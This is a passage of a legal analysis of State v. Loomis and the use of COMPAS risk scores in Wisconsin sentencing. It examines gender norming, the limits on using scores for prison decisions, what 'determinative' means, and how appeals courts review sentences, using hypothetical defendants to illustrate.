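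Bradley took a "pointed example" from the corrections department. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without having committed a violent offense. This can happen because only one of the five items in the published formula measures past violence. The forecast may still be sound if people with that background do commit more violent crimes, but a judge would be wrong to take a high score to mean that the defendant has been violent.

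Bradley agreed that using the score as the determinative factor in a sentence would violate due process. She thought that, used with other evidence, the score gives the judge more complete information and so helps to individualize the sentence. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the program does not take into account, and Northpointe encourages staff to override it. Bradley expected judges to use the same discretion. *Samsa* shows that they can, although the trial judge in that case rejected a low score, which did not help the defendant.

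Her answer is right in principle. Judges use criminal records to assess danger partly because people with long records tend to reoffend more, and nobody thinks that this alone makes a sentence unindividualized. But it is hard for a judge to know when to override a score without knowing what is in it. Horne listed Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment as separate reasons, but the score came largely from the same history. Without knowing the weights, a judge cannot easily tell whether a high score adds information or only repeats the arrests already in the file.

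Rosenberg also argued, drawing on the law professor Sonja Starr, that a judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know how each would affect the defendant's chance of reoffending. A COMPAS bar gives the same estimate of risk whichever sentence the judge is considering.

### Gender as an input or a comparison group

The third claim relied on *State v. Harris* (2010), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court recognized a due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender. Harris was an unemployed father who said the judge had penalized him for staying at home while his child's mother worked. He lost because the court found that the judge's remarks had a factual basis unrelated to Harris's gender. Under *Harris*, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge actually relied on gender.

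Loomis and the State disagreed about how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said the program treats being male as a risk factor, which would raise every man's score. The State said COMPAS uses the same questions for men and women and then ranks each person against a norm group of the same gender.

The two methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a man and a woman have identical raw scores, higher than those of 65 percent of the men in the norm group and 85 percent of the women. If the program ranks each against their own gender, he gets a 7 and she gets a 9. Because men tend to have higher raw scores, ranking Loomis against other men would probably have given him lower risk scores than ranking him against a mixed group.

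The published evidence favors the State's account. Gender does not appear in the violence formula, and the manual lists eight norm groups, four male and four female. Rosenberg pointed to the different offender types that Northpointe describes for men and women, and to a separate product called COMPAS Women. Both show that the company distinguishes between the sexes, but not that it adds points to a defendant's score for being male.

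The court approved the use of gender as accurate without deciding which side was right about how the tool used it. Bradley reasoned that a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often on average, and that using gender to improve accuracy therefore does not discriminate. This reasoning makes sense if gender is an input, but it makes much less sense if gender is used for norming, because ranking men only against other men removes the difference between the sexes from the score. A man and a woman who both score 8 could then have quite different chances of reoffending.

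She also held that Loomis had not met his burden of proof. Horne's stated reasons had included the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, but not gender. Secrecy again put Loomis at a disadvantage, because he had to prove the effect of something that Northpointe would not explain. The Court of Appeals had found it hard to understand the State's suggestion that Loomis should have explained how the gender scales differed.

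Loomis's claim about gender might have gone differently under the Constitution's equal protection clause, which he did not invoke. That clause requires a government to justify treating men and women differently, and a true generalization about averages may not be enough. Loomis did cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an equal protection case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The US Supreme Court struck the law down even though Oklahoma had statistics showing that young men were more likely to drive drunk. Because Loomis argued only due process, he had to prove that the sentencing court had relied on gender, and the ruling leaves the equal protection question open. He had also told the court that racial discrimination was not an issue in the appeal.

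### The brief the court refused

Northpointe asked to file an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) on the history, accuracy and effectiveness of COMPAS. The court refused without giving a reason, and Abrahamson dissented from the refusal.

Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS works and got few answers. She called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem" and the refusal a mistake, because "the court needed all the help it could get." She would also have required trial judges to evaluate the tool on the record, since scholars and commentators disagreed about the merits of risk tools.

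She suggested that the court may have refused Northpointe's brief because the company had a financial interest in the outcome. But the justices could have allowed for that interest when they read the brief, and Bradley's opinion cites the company's manual several times anyway. The court had also accepted briefs before from people with a stake in the outcome, including one in 1996 from David Prosser, who was then speaker of the State Assembly and was one of the justices who decided *Loomis* in 2016.

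Northpointe would probably not have revealed its weights in a public brief, but it could have told the court whether it used gender as an input or only to choose the norm group. That would have settled a dispute the justices left unresolved.

### The petition to the US Supreme Court

In October 2016 Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision. SCOTUSblog's timeline *Loomis v. Wisconsin* shows that Wisconsin at first waived its right to respond. The Court then requested a response, which it does in perhaps 2 or 3 percent of cases, according to a study cited in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017). On March 6, 2017, the Court took the still rarer step of asking for the views of the federal government, which was not a party.

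Wall and colleagues advised the Court not to take the case. They thought the Wisconsin court had ruled correctly on secrecy, and that the gender claim was a poor one to review because nobody had established how COMPAS used gender. The petition also raised race, which Loomis had kept out of the Wisconsin appeal. Only one other state's highest court, Indiana's, had considered risk scores at sentencing, and it had done so under state law. Horne had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so Loomis would probably have gained nothing by winning. But they wrote that risk assessments at sentencing raise "novel constitutional questions" that the Court might need to consider in a future case.

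On June 26, 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court denied the petition in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017), in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The Court hears such a case only if at least four of its nine justices vote to do so, and they may decline for reasons unrelated to whether the lower court was right. The denial left Loomis's sentence in place and the Wisconsin ruling binding on Wisconsin judges. It did not affirm that ruling or set a precedent, and courts in other states remain free to reach a different answer under the federal Constitution. Judging by the objections from Wall and colleagues, a stronger case for review would involve a score that clearly changed the sentence, a record showing how the tool used gender, and an equal protection claim raised from the start.

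## The sentencing decisions a score may and may not inform

Bradley's opinion gives Wisconsin judges two lists, one of decisions that a COMPAS score may inform and one of decisions that it may not "determine". The lists are hard to apply together because a judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but may not use scores to determine whether someone goes to prison.

### The permitted uses

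Bradley names three uses for a score. A judge may use it to divert a low-risk offender from prison, for instance by suspending all or part of the sentence, and to assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. It may also help the judge set the conditions of probation or supervision and decide how to respond if the offender breaks them. Bradley introduces these uses with "such matters as", so there may be others.

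Her wording on diversion closely follows a description of a program in Virginia. The state abolished parole in 1994 and, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, adopted risk assessment to save its prison system from fiscal collapse. The tool covers certain nonviolent drug, fraud and larceny offenders who are already bound for prison. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, found that 46 percent of offenders who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low-risk, which made them eligible for an alternative sentence.

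Setting conditions is the least controversial use, and good evidence supports it. *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (Casey, Warren and Elek, 2011) describes research on more than 13,000 offenders in 53 community treatment facilities. Most of the programs were associated with less reoffending among high-risk people but more among low-risk people. In one program, reoffending was 32 percent lower among high-risk offenders and 29 percent higher among low-risk offenders than in a comparison group. Low-risk people probably did worse because they met others with criminal attitudes and lost touch with jobs and families. A judge who knows which group a defendant belongs to can avoid ordering intensive treatment that would probably do harm. Bradley also mentions drug testing, electronic monitoring and reporting requirements.

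Even this use can lead to prison. A court can respond to a violation by revoking probation, and Casey and colleagues include revocation among the decisions that risk information should inform.

### Where the limits came from

Bradley took the rule that a score may not determine incarceration or the severity of a sentence from the corrections department's notice in Loomis's presentence report. Schimel and Remington told the court that every COMPAS evaluation carried the same notice. But according to Rosenberg, the department instructed staff in its manual to integrate the risk score into the sentence they recommended to the judge.

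In an earlier brief, Rosenberg quoted Horne as saying that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. Bradley concluded that Horne knew about the limits because the notice was in the report, but Horne's account of his training suggests he thought COMPAS could properly be used to choose between prison and probation.

Bradley also relied on the guide by Casey and colleagues, written for the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organization. The Conference of Chief Justices (2011) had endorsed the guide's principles. The first is that judges deciding how severe a sanction should be should not treat risk information as an aggravating factor, which justifies a heavier sentence, or as a mitigating factor, which justifies a lighter one.

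Bradley equated this principle with the rule in the department's notice, but the principle covers only severity. Casey and colleagues take a different view on prison itself, accepting that a judge may imprison an extremely high-risk offender whose guilt does not by itself require prison, if nobody can manage the danger in the community. They add that public safety cannot justify a prison term out of proportion to the crime unless the law explicitly requires one.

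Bradley also took from the guide the rule that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely. Casey and colleagues reason that risk can change after sentencing, depending on what the offender chooses to do. They also tell judges to consider how much supervision the local probation service can provide, what intermediate sanctions exist, and whether treatment is available for the offender's problems. A person with a given score might therefore be a good candidate for probation in one county but not in another.

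Her third source was the Indiana Supreme Court's *Malenchik v. State* (2010). Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it. It held that risk scores are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and should not determine the "gross length" of a sentence, but may inform "the manner in which a sentence is to be served".

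In Indiana, the manner of serving a sentence includes whether to suspend all or part of it. A judge following *Malenchik* could use the score to decide how much of a six-year sentence to suspend, but not to choose between a total of five years and six. The court kept scores out of the total because the tool, according to its manual, was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty", and because a probation officer's ratings may differ from what the judge finds at the hearing.

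The limit applies to low scores too. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) excerpts a companion case in which a man convicted of child molesting wanted his relatively low score to count as a mitigating circumstance. The court held that it could not, and that the trial judge was free to disregard it. The court made an exception for cases involving the death penalty or life without parole, where a low score may count in the defendant's favor.

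Of Bradley's three sources, only the department's notice bars scores from influencing whether a defendant goes to prison. The other two allow that influence but bar scores from affecting the sentence's severity or total length. Most of the trouble with Bradley's lists arises because she combined the three sources without explaining how a judge could follow them all.

### The court's reason

Bradley wrote that sentencing has four main purposes: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (keeping a dangerous person away from the public). COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, so she called it "a poor fit" for deciding the length and severity of a sentence. A high score does not make the crime worse or the defendant more to blame, and it does not help a judge work out what punishment would deter others from committing the same crime.

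This is a good reason not to base a sentence on the score alone, but a weak reason to exclude the score. Risk is central to segregation and relevant to rehabilitation, and Casey and colleagues also connect it with deterring the offender personally. Wisconsin judges must consider the need to protect the public in every case. They may give a longer sentence because a defendant's record suggests he is dangerous, and Bradley does not explain in this argument why they may count their own forecast toward the length but not a statistical one. The formula's secrecy might justify more caution about the statistical forecast, but the formula is just as secret when a judge uses the score to decide on probation.

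She supported her point with a passage from *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016), by the law professor John Monahan and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem. They wrote that assessing risk "plays no role in sentencing decisions based solely on backward-looking perceptions of blameworthiness". Wisconsin does not base sentences solely on blame, so this does not rule out considering risk there. They added that risk should not be used to give offenders more time than they morally deserve, but courts can still consider it below that limit.

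The legal scholar Norval Morris called this approach "limiting retributivism". *Assessing Risk* explains that what the offender deserves sets the upper limit, and a judge may consider the risk of reoffending when choosing a sentence within it. If a burglary deserves at most three years, for example, a judge could give a low-risk burglar probation and a high-risk one two years, but could not give anyone four. Casey and colleagues recommend something similar for the choice between prison and probation. This approach would have given Bradley a consistent rule, but it openly allows judges to imprison people partly because of their scores.

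### Two offenders with the same record

Suppose two men commit equally serious burglaries and have the same number of past arrests and convictions. One is 45, has a steady job and has a risk score of 2. The other is 23, is unemployed and has a risk score of 9. The judge gives the older man probation and the younger man two years in prison. Without the scores, the judge would have given both men the same sentence. Whether the judge has followed the rule seems to depend on what that sentence would have been.

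| Sentence without the scores | Man who scores 2 | Man who scores 9 | Effect of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for both | Probation | Prison | The older man avoids prison |
| Probation for both | Probation | Prison | The younger man goes to prison |

If the judge would otherwise have imprisoned both men, the older man's probation is the diversion that Bradley allows. If the judge would otherwise have given both men probation, the younger man goes to prison because of his score, which she appears to forbid. The sentences are the same either way, and the judge could give the same explanation, that one man is suitable for supervision and the other is not, so an appeals court reading the transcript could not tell which had happened.

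Many judges will not have settled on a sentence before they see the score. Suppose two men, one older and one younger, would each have a 50 percent chance of probation without the scores. With the scores, the older man's chance rises to 90 percent and the younger man's falls to 10 percent, so the younger man's chance of prison rises from 50 to 90 percent. The judge might still sincerely describe this as declining to divert him from prison.

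Soon after the decision, Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a defendant with a high score would be far less likely to receive the minimum sentence or stay out of prison, despite what the court had said about using scores to decide severity and incarceration. He still called the ruling one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk tools so far. In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) argues that these tools could help end mass incarceration by keeping low-risk people out of jail and prison. His comment about high scores is convincing because it follows from using scores at all. If judges are more lenient when scores are low, people with high scores will receive less leniency.

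In an earlier Wisconsin case, the starting point for the sentence was visible because the prosecution and defense had agreed on a plea deal for a man named Paul Zilly. Bruce Murphy, writing in *Urban Milwaukee*, reports that COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for violence and a medium risk for general recidivism. Judge James Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision. His decision is hard to describe as only a refusal to divert Zilly from prison.

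### Whether a score may lower custody but not raise it

The best way to make the two lists consistent is to let scores reduce custody but never increase it. A judge would first choose a sentence based on the offense, the record and the other evidence, without looking at the score. A low score could then move the defendant from prison to probation, but a high score would change nothing. The 23-year-old would go to prison only if the judge had already decided on prison. Babler could not have used the assessment as a reason to reject Zilly's deal.

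This reading gives practical effect to the ban on using scores to determine incarceration, and it fits the aim of keeping low-risk people out of prison. But the legal scholar Christopher Lewis argues that risk-based sentencing is unjust even if judges use scores only to reduce sentences and the scores are reliable for each individual. The younger burglar could still complain that an equally guilty man avoided prison because of a statistical forecast.

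The opinion does not support this reading. Bradley never tells judges to choose a sentence before looking at the score. She lets them use it in assessing whether someone can be supervised safely, and they may conclude that the person cannot. Her rule that the score may not determine that assessment also makes most sense if a high score can count against a defendant. She based the rule on due process, which protects defendants, and a defendant who got probation because of a low score would have no reason to complain.

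The reading also fits poorly with Wisconsin's general approach to sentencing. As Schimel and Remington pointed out, a judge must impose the minimum sentence consistent with the gravity of the offense, the offender's need for rehabilitation and the protection of the public. A judge who follows this rule starts with the lightest adequate sentence and treats evidence of danger as a reason to increase it.

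The court's handling of Loomis's own case is the strongest evidence against the reading that scores may only reduce custody. Horne had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, so he had counted a high score in favor of prison. Under that reading, he had made an error, and the court could have said so and still upheld the sentence, since Horne had said the score made no difference. Instead, Bradley found that Horne had considered the appropriate factors and had not violated due process.

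### The State's narrower reading

Schimel and Remington had offered the court another reading of the department's notice, arguing that "determine" means to decide alone. Under that reading, a judge could not imprison someone solely because of a COMPAS score but could weigh the score with everything else.

Bradley never expressly adopted this reading, but it fits her opinion best. When she applied the limits to Loomis, she used the same test for prison, severity and supervision, asking whether the score had been "determinative." She also called the rule about supervision a "corollary" of the department's limits. That makes sense if the department meant only that a score should not decide the matter alone. But if the department meant to keep scores out of the prison decision completely, a rule that lets them influence the choice of community supervision is an exception to its limits.

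Early press reports disagreed about what the court decided. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* said that judges could not use the data in deciding whether someone goes to prison or gets a longer sentence. ProPublica reported that a score could not be the "determinative factor" in choosing between prison and probation. ProPublica's version is closer to what the court did, but the ABA Journal's is a natural reading of the court's list of prohibitions.

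The State's reading makes the lists consistent, but it deprives the prohibitions of most of their force. A judge could add a year to a sentence partly because of a high score, and the defendant would have no grounds to object unless the score was "determinative". This reading is also hard to reconcile with Bradley's reasoning, because a tool poorly suited to setting the length of a sentence does not become better suited when a judge combines it with other evidence.

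## The meaning of "not determinative" and how appeal courts check it

Whether a Wisconsin judge has misused a COMPAS score depends on the meaning of "determinative", a word Bradley uses throughout the majority opinion but never defines. In some places she writes that a score may not be "the determinative factor", and in another that it "cannot be determinative". The first wording suggests that a sentence has a single determinative factor, while the second leaves room for several. Lawyers could read the word in at least four ways, and the choice of reading matters most to defendants in close cases.

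### Four readings

On the narrowest reading, a score is determinative when it is the judge's only reason for the sentence. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* paraphrases the court this way, saying that a sentence remains individualized because the COMPAS report would not be its "sole basis". Under this reading, the rule would almost never apply. Wisconsin judges already have to consider the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's character and the public's need for protection, so a judge who relied only on the COMPAS scores would have broken the law even before *Loomis*.

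On a second reading, a score is determinative if it would have been enough to produce the sentence whatever else was in the file. A judge who imprisons everyone with a score of 8 or more would break this rule even if he also mentioned each defendant's record. This reading is close to the State's argument that "determine" means to decide alone. It also fits Bradley's concern about individualized sentences, because such a judge would treat everyone with a high score alike.

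Under the third reading, the but-for test, a score is not determinative if the result would have been the same without it. Bradley seems to apply this test when she cites Horne's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

She also writes that the required warnings are partly meant to keep judges from giving scores "undue weight", and that Horne had given Loomis's score "little or no weight". This suggests a fourth reading, in which a score is determinative when a judge gives it more weight than it should have. But the court never said how much weight a score should have. Wisconsin law leaves the weight of each sentencing factor to the trial judge, so an appeals court would have little basis for calling the weight excessive.

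Bradley did not have to choose among these readings because, on her view of the facts, Loomis lost under all of them. Horne had other reasons for the sentence, gave the score little weight and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The opinion therefore leaves open what should happen to a defendant who would have received probation if the judge had not seen the score.

### Considering and relying

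Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately because she thought Bradley had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. The Court of Appeals had asked whether due process prohibits judges from relying on COMPAS, and Roggensack worried that readers would take the court's answer as permission to rely on it. In her view, a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. She took her definitions from a 1974 Webster's dictionary, in which to consider something is to observe, contemplate or weigh it, and to rely on it is "to be dependent" on it or "to place full confidence" in it.

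Her definitions lead this apparent fifth reading of the standard back to the other four. A sentence that depends on a score would have been different without it, which is the but-for test. A judge who places full confidence in a score either lets it decide the matter alone or gives it too much weight. Her definition of "consider" is also a problem, because even a score given little weight can tip a close case toward prison. A judge who weighs the score with everything else in such a case has considered it under one definition and depended on it under the other.

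"Rely" also has a weaker meaning in ordinary Wisconsin sentencing law. A judge relies on information by giving it "explicit attention" and making it part of the basis for the sentence. Horne did both when he named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the State conceded that he had relied on it. If that kind of reliance violated due process, Loomis should have won. Roggensack avoided this result by saying that Horne had "merely mentioned" the assessment. Five other justices joined Bradley's opinion and none joined Roggensack's, so her distinction does not bind trial judges.

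### An illustration with points

Suppose a judge chooses between prison and probation by adding up points for the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and past behavior on supervision. The judge then adds 0, 1 or 2 points for the COMPAS score and imprisons anyone whose total is 9 or more. Real judges do not sentence by adding points, but this simplification shows exactly how the score affects the decision.

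Before the judge looks at the COMPAS score, Allen has 4 points for seriousness, 3 for his record and 2 for supervision, for a total of 9. Brooks has 8 because his shorter record is worth only 2 points and he is otherwise the same. Both men have high COMPAS scores, which add 2 points each and bring Allen to 11 and Brooks to 10. Both go to prison, but Brooks would have received probation without the score.

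| A score is determinative if | Allen's sentence | Brooks's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It is the only reason | Allowed | Allowed |
| It would be enough alone | Allowed | Allowed |
| The result would differ without it | Allowed | Forbidden |
| It gets too much weight | Depends on the proper weight | Depends on the proper weight |
| The sentence depends on it (Roggensack) | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first two readings could not protect anyone under this judge's system, including Allen and Brooks, because a score's 2 points alone cannot reach the 9 needed for prison. The reading about weight gives the same result for both men, since the judge gave their scores the same weight. If a score should never count for more than 1 point, the judge made a mistake in both cases. Correcting it would leave Allen with 10 points and Brooks with 9, and both would still go to prison.

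Only the but-for test, or Roggensack's version of it, separates the two cases. But it doesn't fit Bradley's phrase "the determinative factor" very well, because it gives Brooks four determinative factors: his score, his record, the seriousness of the crime and his past supervision. Brooks has one point more than a prison sentence requires, and each factor is worth at least 2, so removing any one of them would keep him out of prison.

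### Whether a score can be useful without changing the result

The but-for test gives the court's rule the most force, but it lets a judge count a score against a defendant only when the score doesn't change the choice between prison and probation. This makes scores almost useless for that choice, because information helps with a decision only if it could change it. In the example, people with 9 points before the score go to prison and people with 6 or fewer get probation, whatever the score, so the judge could leave the COMPAS report unread in those cases. The score can change the outcome only for people with 7 or 8 points, and whenever it sends one of them to prison, the but-for test forbids the sentence.

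The test is even harder to apply to the length of a sentence. A judge who adds one month because of a score has changed the result, so under a strict but-for test a high score could not add any time. Bradley cannot have meant the test to apply this strictly to every use of a score, because she approved using low scores to divert people from prison, which also changes the result.

One reply to this dilemma is that a score can corroborate what a judge already thinks. Horne said that the high COMPAS scores "reinforced" what he had concluded from the other factors. But corroboration is useful only if the judge would also have taken a contrary score seriously. If three low scores would have made Horne reconsider the sentence, the high scores had a real role even though they agreed with him. Otherwise, he didn't need them. The but-for test allows that role as long as the score agrees with the judge.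 When the score points to a harsher sentence than the other evidence does, the judge has to disregard it, which is an odd way to treat evidence that is supposed to be informative.

A score can also make a judge look at the file again. Suppose a judge who is leaning toward probation sees a risk score of 9, rereads the record and notices three failed terms of supervision. Those failures may justify prison by themselves, although the judge would have missed them without the score. The but-for test, read literally, forbids this prison sentence too. It would be more sensible to ask whether the remaining reasons would have persuaded the same judge, even if the judge noticed them only because of the score.

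The dilemma mostly disappears when a judge sets the conditions of supervision, because there the score is supposed to change the result. A judge who has chosen probation for other reasons can use the score to decide on drug testing or electronic monitoring. But this doesn't answer Loomis's objection to the use of the score in sending him to prison.

The strongest reply is that evidence can contribute to a decision without being enough to decide it. Brooks's four items add up to 10, none would be enough alone, and it seems arbitrary to single out the score as what determined his sentence. People usually talk about evidence this way, and it fits Bradley's description of COMPAS as "only one of many factors". But this reply replaces the but-for test with a much weaker rule, that the score must not be enough by itself to decide the sentence, and under that rule Brooks has no complaint. If high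 scores inform the choice between prison and probation at all, some people like Brooks will go to prison because of them. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has good reason to keep high scores out of the decision altogether, which is close to what Loomis asked for.

### What a judge must explain and a defendant must prove

Bradley's main safeguard is to require a judge who uses a COMPAS score to explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". This requirement would catch a judge who cited only the score, but it probably would not help Brooks. A serious crime, a criminal record and a poor history on supervision can support either prison or probation, and an appeals court would often uphold either sentence. Brooks's judge could truthfully list 8 points' worth of reasons for prison, even though those reasons alone would have led the same judge to choose probation.

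The duty also adds little to earlier law, because *Gallion* already required judges to explain, using the facts, how each part of a sentence serves the sentence's purposes.

Appeals courts then review the explanation deferentially. They ask whether the judge erroneously exercised discretion, for example by giving no reasoned explanation or by relying on a clearly improper factor, not whether they would have chosen the same sentence. Roggensack cited a "strong presumption of reasonability" in favor of the trial judge, who is best placed to consider the factors and the defendant's demeanor. A defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor, as Loomis did about gender, must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not.

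Later cases show how hard this is. In *State of Wisconsin v. Octavia W. Dodson*, Justice Karofsky (2022), writing for four of the seven justices, rejected a claim that a judge had wrongly counted a man's lawful gun ownership against him. In *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals quotes the *Dodson* test, under which a defendant loses unless the transcript clearly shows that the improper factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence". The claim also fails if the judge's remark had a "reasonable nexus" (connection) to a proper sentencing factor.

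The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2022) applied a similar test in *State v. Whitaker*. The defendant had sexually assaulted three of his sisters, and the trial judge referred to the Amish community when sentencing him. The justices found no sign that the judge had increased the sentence "solely because of" the defendant's religion or his association with the Amish. The Wisconsin State Public Defender titled its summary of the case *SCOW okays sending message to Amish, notes sentencing law may need clarification* (2022), which suggests that the test is not entirely settled.

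None of these three cases involved COMPAS, but a defendant who accused a judge of misusing a score could well face the same test. The "reasonable nexus" rule alone might defeat most complaints, because a risk score nearly always has some connection to protecting the public. Brooks could argue that the score by itself made the difference between probation and prison, but *Morales* suggests that he would lose, because his judge would have proper reasons to point to. Morales complained that his judge had held his silence against him, both when he failed to name anything good he had done in jail and when he refused to give information for his presentence report. The appeals court found that the judge had mainly wanted to protect children from him, a goal unrelated to his silence.

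Wisconsin's rule is much more favorable to defendants when a judge has relied on false information. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing* (2006), the state Supreme Court held in *State v. Tiepelman* that a defendant must show that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it, but not that the mistake changed the sentence. The State must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, as the Wisconsin Court of Appeals explained in *State v. Michael J. Wegge*. In a later case brought by a defendant named Menger, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2025) noted that the State can do this by showing that the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway.

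This is also a but-for test, but the State has to meet it. Under that rule, Brooks would have a strong case if his score was wrong, because the record would show that he had only 8 points without it. But he would first have to prove that the score was inaccurate. An error in the 21 listed answers might be enough. Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so an error there is almost impossible for a defendant to prove. A defendant whose answers are correct would have to make the much harder claim that the judge used the score improperly.

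### Horne's statement that nothing would have changed

In Loomis's case, the most direct evidence of the score's effect came from Horne. At a hearing in January 2015, almost seventeen months after the sentencing, he said that without any mention of the risk assessment the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He said he had first identified factors in Loomis's history and offenses, and had then consulted COMPAS, which supported his evaluation. Bradley quotes these remarks and returns to them when she concludes that Horne did not violate due process.

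Horne's original explanation gives his claim some support. He gave two grounds for ruling out probation, the seriousness of the crime and a high risk of reoffending. The first had nothing to do with COMPAS, and Loomis's history and his record on supervision would support the second even without it. Horne also believed that Loomis had been in the car during a shooting. Loomis therefore looks more like Allen than Brooks, and Horne was probably right that he would have sent Loomis to prison anyway.

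The claim is less convincing about the length of the sentence. "Exactly the same" would have to mean six years of confinement and five of extended supervision, not just some prison term. Horne's stated reasons explain why he rejected probation, but they do not show that he would have chosen six years rather than five and a half if all three COMPAS risk scores had been low.

Bradley's finding that Horne gave the score "little or no weight" is also hard to accept. Horne named the assessment tools among his reasons, and according to Rosenberg, he had referred earlier in the hearing to the presentence report writer's use of them. The Court of Appeals concluded that he had relied on COMPAS. The record better supports the narrower finding that the score had some weight but probably did not determine whether Loomis received prison or probation.

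At oral argument, Rosenberg weakened his position by acknowledging that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. Bradley treated this concession as significant, but it shows only that the other factors could lawfully support the sentence. Brooks's lawyer might have to concede the same, since a judge could lawfully imprison someone with Brooks's record and crime.

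Asking the judge has weaknesses as a general method of proof. The question comes up only after a defendant has complained, and a judge who admits that the score made a difference may have to admit a constitutional error and hold another sentencing. The judge must also reconstruct a decision from months or years earlier. Even an honest judge with a perfect memory may not know whether the score affected the sentence. The *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis*, points to anchoring, the tendency of available evidence to pull later judgments toward it, even when the evidence is weak. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score may increase a sentence without realizing that the score was the cause.

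Wisconsin lawyers had complained about such statements long before COMPAS. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Sentencing Case Analysis* (2002) called it "standard operating procedure" for trial judges to say that disputed information had played no role in a sentence, and for appeals courts to accept their word. The article welcomed *State v. Groth*, a homicide case, as a rare exception. The prosecution had told the sentencing judge that Groth beat pregnant women, and the State later conceded that nothing in the record supported this claim. The judge denied having relied on it.

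The Wisconsin Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing for Groth anyway. *Sentencing* (2002), a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, explains that a judge's later denial does not bind an appeals court, which may review the record for itself. The record in *Groth* showed that the denial was at least partly inaccurate, because at sentencing the judge had seemed to adopt the prosecutor's remark.

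Bradley did compare Horne's statement with the sentencing transcript and found them consistent. But this kind of check works best when the transcript contradicts the judge, as it did in *Groth*. Horne's explanation in 2013 listed the crime, the record, past supervision and the score, and a judge could give the same list for Allen or for Brooks. The transcript would therefore be consistent with Horne's claim even if the score had changed the sentence.

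Judges could produce better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, then explaining any later change. An appeals court would then know what the judge thought without the score and wouldn't have to rely on the judge's memory. A judge who expected an appeal might avoid making any changes, but the method would still distinguish Allen from Brooks much more reliably than a statement made at a later hearing.

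### Abrahamson's stricter duty

Justice Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion, which requires a judge to explain the reasons for a sentence other than the score. She would also have required the judge to discuss the score at sentencing, with "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant.

She considered this part of the ordinary duty to explain a sentence. She recognized that trial courts have many demands and few resources, but thought it would help judges keep up with research, give appeals courts a record to review, and give the defendant and the public a reason they could understand. She also cited a 2014 warning by Eric Holder, then US attorney general, that basing sentences on factors such as education or neighborhood could undermine individualized justice.

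Under her rule, Horne might have had to explain why he could learn much about a man in La Crosse by comparing him with a national sample, or why he trusted the violence scale. A judge who could not explain such things would have a good reason to set the score aside. Requiring an explanation would be better than letting a judge list the score among the reasons for a sentence without discussing its quality.

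But the rule would not settle Brooks's case, because his judge could discuss COMPAS carefully, find it moderately reliable and then imprison him because of it. The rule also requires trial judges to evaluate a tool that the Supreme Court, by Abrahamson's account, did not understand after two rounds of briefs and an oral argument. Without the tool's weights or a Wisconsin validation study, many judges would probably read the same standard paragraph in every case.

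Abrahamson did not apply her rule strictly to Loomis. She voted to uphold his sentence, although the remarks Bradley quotes from Horne do not discuss the tool's strengths or weaknesses. No other justice joined her concurrence, so Wisconsin judges do not have to follow it.

### Later Wisconsin appeals

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied the *Loomis* limits in *State v. Brandon A. Jones* (2016), four and a half months after *Loomis* was decided. Jones, who was 26, had pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting a 15-year-old girl. The prosecution recommended probation, with a prison sentence that he would serve only if he failed on supervision. Judge David Borowski rejected the recommendation, called Jones a "predator" and sentenced him to five years of confinement and five of extended supervision. Borowski had a COMPAS report and briefly reviewed several of the scores.

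Jones's appointed lawyer had told the appeals court that there was nothing worth appealing. Wisconsin's appeals judges check the record themselves in such cases, and here they raised the COMPAS question on their own. They quoted the *Loomis* limits and found no arguable problem, because Borowski had commented on the report "only briefly" and his comments implied that it was one of many factors. The one score they described in any detail, on work and education, had helped Jones, because Borowski took it as a sign of possible cognitive problems and counted those as a mitigating factor.

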